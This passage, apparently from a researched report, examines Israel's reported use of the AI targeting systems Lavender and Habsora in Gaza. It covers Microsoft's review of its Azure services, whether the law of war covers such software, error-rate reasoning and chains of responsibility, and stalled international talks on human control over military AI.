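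| Mid-2025 | Investigation of executives (Albanese) | Investigate | ICC and national courts | No case over the targeting systems is known |
| 26 September 2025 | Suspension of every service that contributes to abuses (Human Rights Watch and partners) | Restrict | Microsoft | Many contracts continued |
| 7 May 2026 | Publication of the inquiry's findings (EFF and others) | Disclose | Microsoft | A summary, in June 2026 |

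### Investigations and courts

Israel has investigated some individual incidents. Within days of the World Central Kitchen killings, it acknowledged mistakes and announced disciplinary measures. After soldiers shot dead three Israeli hostages, one of them holding a white flag, the army concluded that the soldiers had not followed the rules of engagement. Such inquiries check whether soldiers broke the rules, but the officers who described Lavender mostly objected to the rules themselves. An inquiry could therefore find that everyone had followed orders without examining the officers' allegations. In October 2026, Netanyahu asked for an investigation of the participants in *NAZA*, not of the practices they described.

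The UN Commission of Inquiry has not had access to Israeli targeting records. It sent Israel six requests for information and access and received no answer, according to its *Report of the Independent International Commission of Inquiry* (2024). Israeli officials publicly refused to cooperate.

The commission nevertheless concluded that the government had given the military blanket authorisation to target civilian locations widely and indiscriminately. Its evidence included public remarks by officials. An IDF spokesman, for example, said on 10 October 2023 that the army attacked wherever there was "an inkling of intelligence". Such remarks are relevant to policy, though some may have been wartime rhetoric, but they cannot show how anyone chose a particular target. The conclusion therefore neither confirms the reports about Lavender nor depends on them. In September 2025 the commission concluded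 that Israel had committed genocide in Gaza, a finding Israel rejected.

The ICC, which tries individuals, issued arrest warrants in November 2024 for Netanyahu and the former defence minister Yoav Gallant. The charges it announced centred on starvation as a method of warfare, murder and persecution, but also covered intentional attacks on civilians. The judges said the prosecution's material on those attacks allowed findings on only two incidents. The announcement does not mention AI. The warrants are secret, so their full reasoning could address targeting, but nothing public suggests that it does.

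The International Court of Justice issued three interim orders in 2024 in South Africa's genocide case against Israel. They dealt with preventing genocide, letting in aid and halting the offensive in Rafah, and none addressed targeting software. The January order did require Israel to preserve evidence related to the alleged genocide. That could plausibly cover records of how the IDF selected its targets, but it is not known whether Israel has kept Lavender's records.

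### What Microsoft stopped

Microsoft (2025) said in May 2025 that it had found no evidence that anyone had used its cloud platform, Azure, or its AI to target or harm people in Gaza. It had interviewed dozens of employees and examined documents. It acknowledged that it could not see what customers did with its software on their own servers, or what the Israeli defence ministry did on other companies' clouds.

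On 6 August the Guardian, working with +972 and Local Call, reported that Unit 8200 stored recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Azure. Microsoft hired the law firm Covington & Burling to investigate. On 25 September Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the company had found evidence supporting parts of the story, including that Israel's defence ministry used Azure storage in the Netherlands and AI services. Microsoft had therefore disabled certain cloud storage and AI services for a unit of the ministry. Smith said the aim was to ensure that nobody used Microsoft's services for mass surveillance of civilians, and he did not mention targeting.

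Surveillance and targeting may still have been connected. Sources in Unit 8200 told the journalists that the unit had used the calls to research and identify bombing targets in Gaza. The Decoder, summarising the Guardian's reporting, adds that the unit used Azure to transcribe and translate intercepted material, which it could then cross-check with Israel's AI targeting systems. If these accounts are right, the service Microsoft withdrew had supplied some of the intelligence behind the strikes. Microsoft has made no finding on whether it did.

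To protect customer privacy, neither Microsoft nor its lawyers looked at the military's data during the company's inquiry. They relied on Microsoft's own business records, which can show how much storage a customer bought but not whether an analyst used a recording to choose a house as a target. Smith acknowledged that the Guardian's sources had information that Microsoft could not access. The company's May 2025 statement is therefore weak evidence that its products played no part in targeting.

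The practical effect of the cut-off is also uncertain. The unit appears to have moved the data out of the country after the Guardian's August report, and sources told the newspaper the unit planned to transfer it to Amazon's cloud. Many of Microsoft's other agreements with the ministry continued, including licences for Windows and Office. The Israeli newspaper Globes reported that the ministry wanted to renew its contract on a smaller scale at the end of 2026.

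Microsoft closed the inquiry in June 2026, according to The National's *Microsoft to strengthen human rights governance after review into Israeli military's use* (2026). The findings had not changed since September. In its *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, Microsoft promised stricter reviews before it signs national security contracts, regular checks on how its policies apply in conflict zones, and clearer guidance for staff. It had also opened an anonymous channel for employees' concerns. The summary does not list the services Microsoft disabled or mention the departure of Alon Haimovich, the head of Microsoft Israel, whom Globes had linked to an internal investigation of the subsidiary's work with the ministry. The new reviews may affect future contracts, but they provide no further information about how the IDF chose its targets.

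### Why the demands have stalled

The IDF holds nearly all the evidence an investigator would need. To show that a mistake by Lavender led to a particular death, the investigator would have to match a strike with the target's entry in the system and a record of what the analyst and commander checked. Survivors and satellite images can help establish the strike, but only the IDF has the entry and the record. Israel has not let the Special Committee into the occupied territories since the General Assembly created it in 1968.

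Outsiders have seen operational data at least once, apparently because of a mistake. In May 2024 Human Rights Watch found data in the source code of the IDF's evacuation website that seemed to come from the military's systems for tracking civilian movement and predicting the harm from attacks. The data included the surnames of the largest extended families in each block. It helped Human Rights Watch study how the IDF estimated civilian presence, but it did not include Lavender's scores or the reasons for any strike.

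Witnesses could supply some of the missing information, but a court or commission would want the date, the address and the names of those who approved the strike. Few people would have worked on any one target, so these details could identify the witness. A journalist can publish an officer's account without naming the officer. A criminal court can also withhold a witness's name from the public, but it must let the defence challenge the evidence.

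No existing body can easily overcome these problems. The Human Rights Council and its commission can ask for records but cannot force Israel to hand them over. Israel is not a member of the ICC and disputes its jurisdiction, and the court relies on states to make arrests. The ICJ case concerns the Genocide Convention, so an unlawful strike matters there only if it helps prove genocide. The United States could ask for information as Israel's main arms supplier, but it has not published any findings from Kirby's inquiry.

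## Does existing law cover AI-assisted targeting, and what rules on human control have followed?

The law of war applies to every strike that Habsora or Lavender helped prepare, because it binds the people who plan and order attacks, whatever software they use. But states have not agreed on any binding rules specifically for software that recommends targets. The main treaty talks concern autonomous weapons, which do not include these systems.

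### Why they are not autonomous weapons

Human Rights Watch classifies Habsora and Lavender as data processing systems, not autonomous weapons, because people still decide on each attack. It has no obvious motive to define autonomous weapons narrowly, since it has long sought a treaty against them and co-founded Stop Killer Robots, a campaign of more than 300 organisations. The campaign classifies Lavender the same way, but says its use shows a loss of meaningful human control similar to that with autonomous weapons.

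A person who spends 20 seconds checking that a target is male has arguably not decided anything, which is a good reason to doubt that people were in control. But it is a poor basis for classifying software, because the same program would then change category depending on how careful the officer using it was. Woodcock and Rehak also place Lavender at an early stage of the "kill chain", the sequence of steps that leads to an attack. Its results pass through coordination and timing systems before they reach the schedules of aircraft or ground troops.

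This classification matters for diplomacy because a treaty that required a person to approve every target might change nothing about Lavender, since a person already approves its targets. Human Rights Watch therefore makes separate demands for the two kinds of system. It wants a binding treaty on autonomous weapons. For decision support, its *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) calls for an immediate moratorium on using AI as the basis for targeting decisions until states adopt safeguards.

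### The rules that bind Israel

The most detailed rules on attacks are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 supplement to the Geneva Conventions that Israel has not joined. Israel is still bound by customary law, the rules that states follow in practice and accept as obligatory. These rules require distinction, proportionality and precautions, including verifying targets. Michael Schmitt, a professor at West Point, writes in the Lieber Institute's *The Gospel, Lavender, and the Law of Armed Conflict* (2024) that Israel also accepts the Protocol's definition of a military objective as customary law.

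The Protocol also requires that a person be considered a civilian in case of doubt. Human Rights Watch and Stop Killer Robots rely on this presumption. States have disagreed about how far it binds countries that have not joined the Protocol, so the duty to verify is a stronger basis for a case against Israel.

### Is it lawful to rely on such a tool?

Schmitt argues that neither system is inherently unlawful. Modern armies collect more intelligence than analysts can read, and some targeting errors happen because somebody overlooked or misdirected a report. A tool that gathers the relevant information gives analysts more time to assess it and makes them less likely to rely on old data. Schmitt even thinks one could argue that, in some circumstances, an army would breach its duty to take precautions if it failed to use such a tool.

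He thinks criticism of the 20-second reviews ignores their context, because the review is only one step in a longer process. Similarly, Israeli experts cited in the Lieber Institute's *AI-Based Targeting in Gaza* (2024) place the systems at the "very preliminary stages" of producing a target. But software may assist with later steps too. *The Use of the ‘Lavender’ in Gaza and the Law of Targeting* (Andersin, 2025) cites the Israeli scholars Tal Mimran and Gal Dahan on Fire Factory, another IDF system, which helps prioritise and allocate targets. Later steps protect against a wrong identification only if someone re-examines it.

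Schmitt acknowledges that he has no first-hand knowledge of how the IDF uses the systems. Much like the IDF, he describes Lavender as a database with no predictive function. He published his analysis six months before three officers told the New York Times that some units treated a listing as confirmation. He also calls reports that analysts accept the output without further assessment "especially troubling". His disagreement with the critics is therefore largely about what Lavender does and how carefully people checked its results.

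Rehak describes a person's score as a statistical "likeness" to known militants. Critics argue that this likeness is not a lawful ground for attack. Someone must first establish that the person is a member of a militant group, and an officer who never looks at the underlying intelligence cannot do that. Human Rights Watch concludes that if Israeli forces acted on the tools' output without sufficient scrutiny and harmed civilians, they violated the laws of war and may have committed war crimes.

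Human Rights Watch also warns of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output without checking it enough. Schmitt replies that soldiers often trust their own instincts over a machine, and that commanders dislike giving up control. Both tendencies are plausible, but the officers who spoke to Abraham described pressure to produce targets, which makes it easier to accept a name than to question it.

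The law requires only feasible precautions, meaning those that are practically possible in the circumstances, and the IDF has said that some methods of estimating civilian presence were not feasible in certain phases of the war. Human Rights Watch responds that an army cannot create time pressure by choosing a faster method and then use that pressure as an excuse. This is the strongest legal argument against the reported practice. It carries little weight when a militant is about to fire a rocket, but it is far more persuasive for a planned strike on a junior operative at home, where the army could often have waited for a proper check with little disadvantage.

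Woodcock and Rehak go further and conclude that the use of Lavender leads to systematic violations. Their conclusion holds only if the officers' account is accurate and the practice was general. Human Rights Watch's conditional conclusion is easier to defend on the public evidence.

### What an error rate can prove

An error rate of 10 percent does not by itself make a method unlawful, because the law sets no maximum. Lavender would be an improvement if analysts working without it wrongly identified 15 percent of their targets, but much worse if they wrongly identified only 2 percent. The IDF has not published an error rate for Lavender or for analysts working without it.

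Individuals on a list can also differ from its average. If 800 of 1,000 people on a list each have a 97 percent chance of being militants and the other 200 each have a 62 percent chance, the list is 90 percent accurate overall, with 776 expected militants in the first group and 124 in the second. Yet an attack on any one of the 200 has a 38 percent chance of targeting the wrong person. Commanders must have reasonable grounds for each attack, so the list's average accuracy cannot justify all of them.

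The duty to verify applies even if the machine is more accurate than people. As an invented example, suppose that 100 of the 1,000 names are wrong, and that analysts can check each name against an independent source. The source confirms 90 percent of real militants but also, mistakenly, 20 percent of the others. This check would leave 810 militants and 20 mistakes on the list, an error rate of 2.4 percent. Checking only that the target is a man would leave nearly all 100 mistakes. This difference is why the missing check matters more in law than the machine's accuracy. If the better check was feasible, skipping it was a breach, whatever the error rate of human analysts working alone.

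### Who is responsible?

An analyst might approve a name because Lavender listed it, a second officer might approve it because the analyst did, and a commander might approve it because both of them did. The developers can say that they only built an aid. If a civilian dies, each of them can say that someone else should have checked.

Israel can be responsible as a state even if no one identifies which person or step in the targeting process failed. Schmitt points out that a state is responsible for its soldiers' conduct even when they exceed their authority. Individual criminal responsibility is harder to establish because prosecutors generally have to prove what a particular person knew and intended, and an analyst may honestly have believed that the target was a militant. Verfassungsblog's *Gaza, Artificial Intelligence, and Kill Lists* (2024) reports warnings that officers who work with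 such systems fall into a "routinization" that weakens responsibility. Human Rights Watch adds that opaque software and classified contracts make it harder for victims to obtain a remedy.

But some people in the chain knew more than others. If the officers' account is right, those who approved the wholesale use of Lavender's lists had seen the sample's results and knew roughly how often the lists would be wrong. They were therefore better placed than an analyst reviewing a single name to require more checks. Commanders can also be criminally liable if they knew or should have known about subordinates' crimes and failed to prevent them. An investigation should therefore begin with the decision to adopt the lists. The developers' responsibility would depend partly on what they told the army about errors and whether they warned against relying on the output alone.

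### When each strike can be defended

Neil Renic and Elke Schwarz, who study the ethics of war, object that such systems expand targeting instead of refining it. Noah Sylvia, in the RUSI commentary, concluded the same about the IDF's use of AI. An army that needs weeks to find a target has reason to concentrate on the most important ones, but if it needs only seconds, it can work its way down to people whose deaths bring little military advantage. Proportionality then becomes harder to satisfy, because five expected civilian deaths might be lawful in a strike on a brigade commander but excessive in one on a junior operative, even if he has been correctly identified.

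Ben Daniel argues that the laws of war assess attacks one at a time and so reveal almost nothing about the overall result once an army produces targets by the thousand. If each of 5,000 strikes is expected to kill three civilians, the expected total is 15,000, but no commander has to justify that number. This is a fair criticism of the proportionality rule, though less so of the law as a whole. Armies must also take constant care to spare civilians throughout their operations, and the law on crimes against humanity and genocide covers patterns of conduct. But constant care is a vague standard and those crimes are hard to prove, so a campaign could kill a great many civilians without clearly breaking any of these rules.

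The usual reply is that the fault lies in policy and discipline. Sylvia judges the IDF harshly but blames failures of accuracy and discrimination solely on human choices. Schmitt lists laziness, incompetence and indifference to verification among the causes of poor checking, and notes that armies had these problems before AI. In +972 Magazine's *Why human agency is still central to Israel’s AI-powered warfare*, the legal scholar Alonso Gurmendi Dunkelberg was struck by how much autonomy and reliability the army had attributed to the technology.

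This reply is right about who is to blame, but it is not an argument against regulating the tool. Armies buy these systems largely for their speed, and wartime commanders will usually want more targets. Careless approval is therefore a predictable failure, and discipline is least reliable when demand for targets is highest.

### Talks, resolutions and summits

States have discussed military AI in several forums, but none has produced binding rules on decision support.

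| Process | Covers decision support? | Binding? | Israel and major powers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons talks, November 2026 | No | No | Israel, Russia and the US resisted a timetable for binding rules |
| UN General Assembly resolution on military AI, December 2024 | Yes | No | The US voted in favour |
| UN General Assembly resolution on military AI, December 2025 | Yes | No | Israel, Russia and the US voted against |
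| Summit on responsible military AI (REAIM), February 2026 | Yes | No | The US and China did not endorse the declaration |

The autonomous weapons talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which 128 countries have ratified. Its members decide by consensus, so any one can block an agreement. In October 2026, 50 states called for negotiations on a binding protocol, with 25 days of meetings in 2027, according to Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026), which summarises a Guardian report. That month, 163 states supported a General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*.

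The convention's review conference in Geneva ended on 21 November without a commitment to binding rules. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, a newsletter from the advocacy group Lex International, describes how the text weakened. Most states had backed negotiating a legally binding protocol by 2028. By two o'clock on the last night, the draft referred to negotiating "an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia still objected, and by half past three "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the reference to prohibitions was gone. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the outcome a "significant achievement", while activists said the mandate had been watered down. Even the stronger draft would probably not have covered Lavender,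 though a definition of human control agreed there could have served as a model for rules on decision-support systems.

The General Assembly's resolutions on military AI are broader. The Netherlands and South Korea first proposed one in 2024. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* notes that the United States supported that text but opposed its successor. The United States explained that it would reject any UN attempt to assert control over AI. The 2025 resolution passed by 167 votes to 5 with 5 abstentions, according to a United Nations summary. China neither opposed it nor abstained.

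The resolution's main practical result was three days of informal exchanges in Geneva in June 2026. Vestner and Cleobury (2026), in *AI in the Military Domain*, treat these as a new forum for discussing international norms. Decision-support systems are therefore now on the UN's agenda, but there are no negotiations on them.

The REAIM summits, which began in The Hague in 2023, cover military AI in general and produce voluntary commitments. At the 2026 summit in A Coruña, Spain, 35 of the 85 countries that attended endorsed its declaration. Human Rights Watch criticises the summits' earlier documents for abstract language about "responsibility" that could obscure duties states already have.

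There is little evidence that the war in Gaza changed any of these outcomes. The autonomous weapons talks and the first REAIM summit predate it. The war has clearly influenced what campaigners say. Human Rights Watch cited Lavender in its briefing for the June 2026 exchanges, alongside cases from Ukraine and the American campaign against Iran. But no public record shows that the reports about Lavender changed a government's vote or the wording of a resolution.

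### What human control would have to specify

A rule that only requires a human decision would permit the practice Abraham's sources described. To prevent that practice, a rule would have to specify what the person must be able to do, and several proposals partly do this.

Andersin stresses that commanders need enough time to verify targets generated by an algorithm. Human Rights Watch wants the speed and scale of operations to stay within users' cognitive capacities. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) has warned that a faster tempo can prevent thorough scrutiny of intelligence. A single minimum review time would be crude because, as Schmitt notes, analysts can verify a rocket launcher much faster than a person's role in an armed group. But any serious minimum would limit the number of targets. If each review took one hour, 100 analysts working eight-hour days would need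 46 days to review 37,000 names.

Sylvia argues that both the analyst and the commander must understand how and why a model produced a target, and that other kinds of intelligence should corroborate it. Schmitt believes that Habsora's users can see the raw intelligence, but the officers who described Lavender said nobody required them to look at it. Because access alone is not enough, a rule should require reviewers to record which independent evidence they used.

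Human Rights Watch asks states to ensure that life-and-death decisions are not automated in practice. This implies that analysts must be able to reject the system's suggestions without penalty, which is difficult if superiors judge them by how many targets they produce. Auditors could check how often analysts reject suggestions. A rate near zero would be a warning sign, though it could also mean that the suggestions were good.

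Human Rights Watch proposes common practices for testing systems before armies use them, and warns that data from one conflict may be poorly suited to testing systems for another. Testing would also have to continue during a war, because mass displacement and every change to the threshold make earlier error rates outdated.

Human Rights Watch also calls for traceability, auditing and reporting. For Lavender, useful records would include the score, the threshold in use that day, the evidence consulted and the name of each person who approved the target, so that a reviewer could see who relied on whom.

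Sylvia recommends that armies find out whom each strike killed and use the results to correct their models. +972 reported that the IDF stopped damage assessments for strikes on junior militants, but the military official who spoke to i24NEWS said a separate unit reviewed strikes afterward. Without such checks, an army that kills the wrong man may record him as a militant and later train its model on that record.
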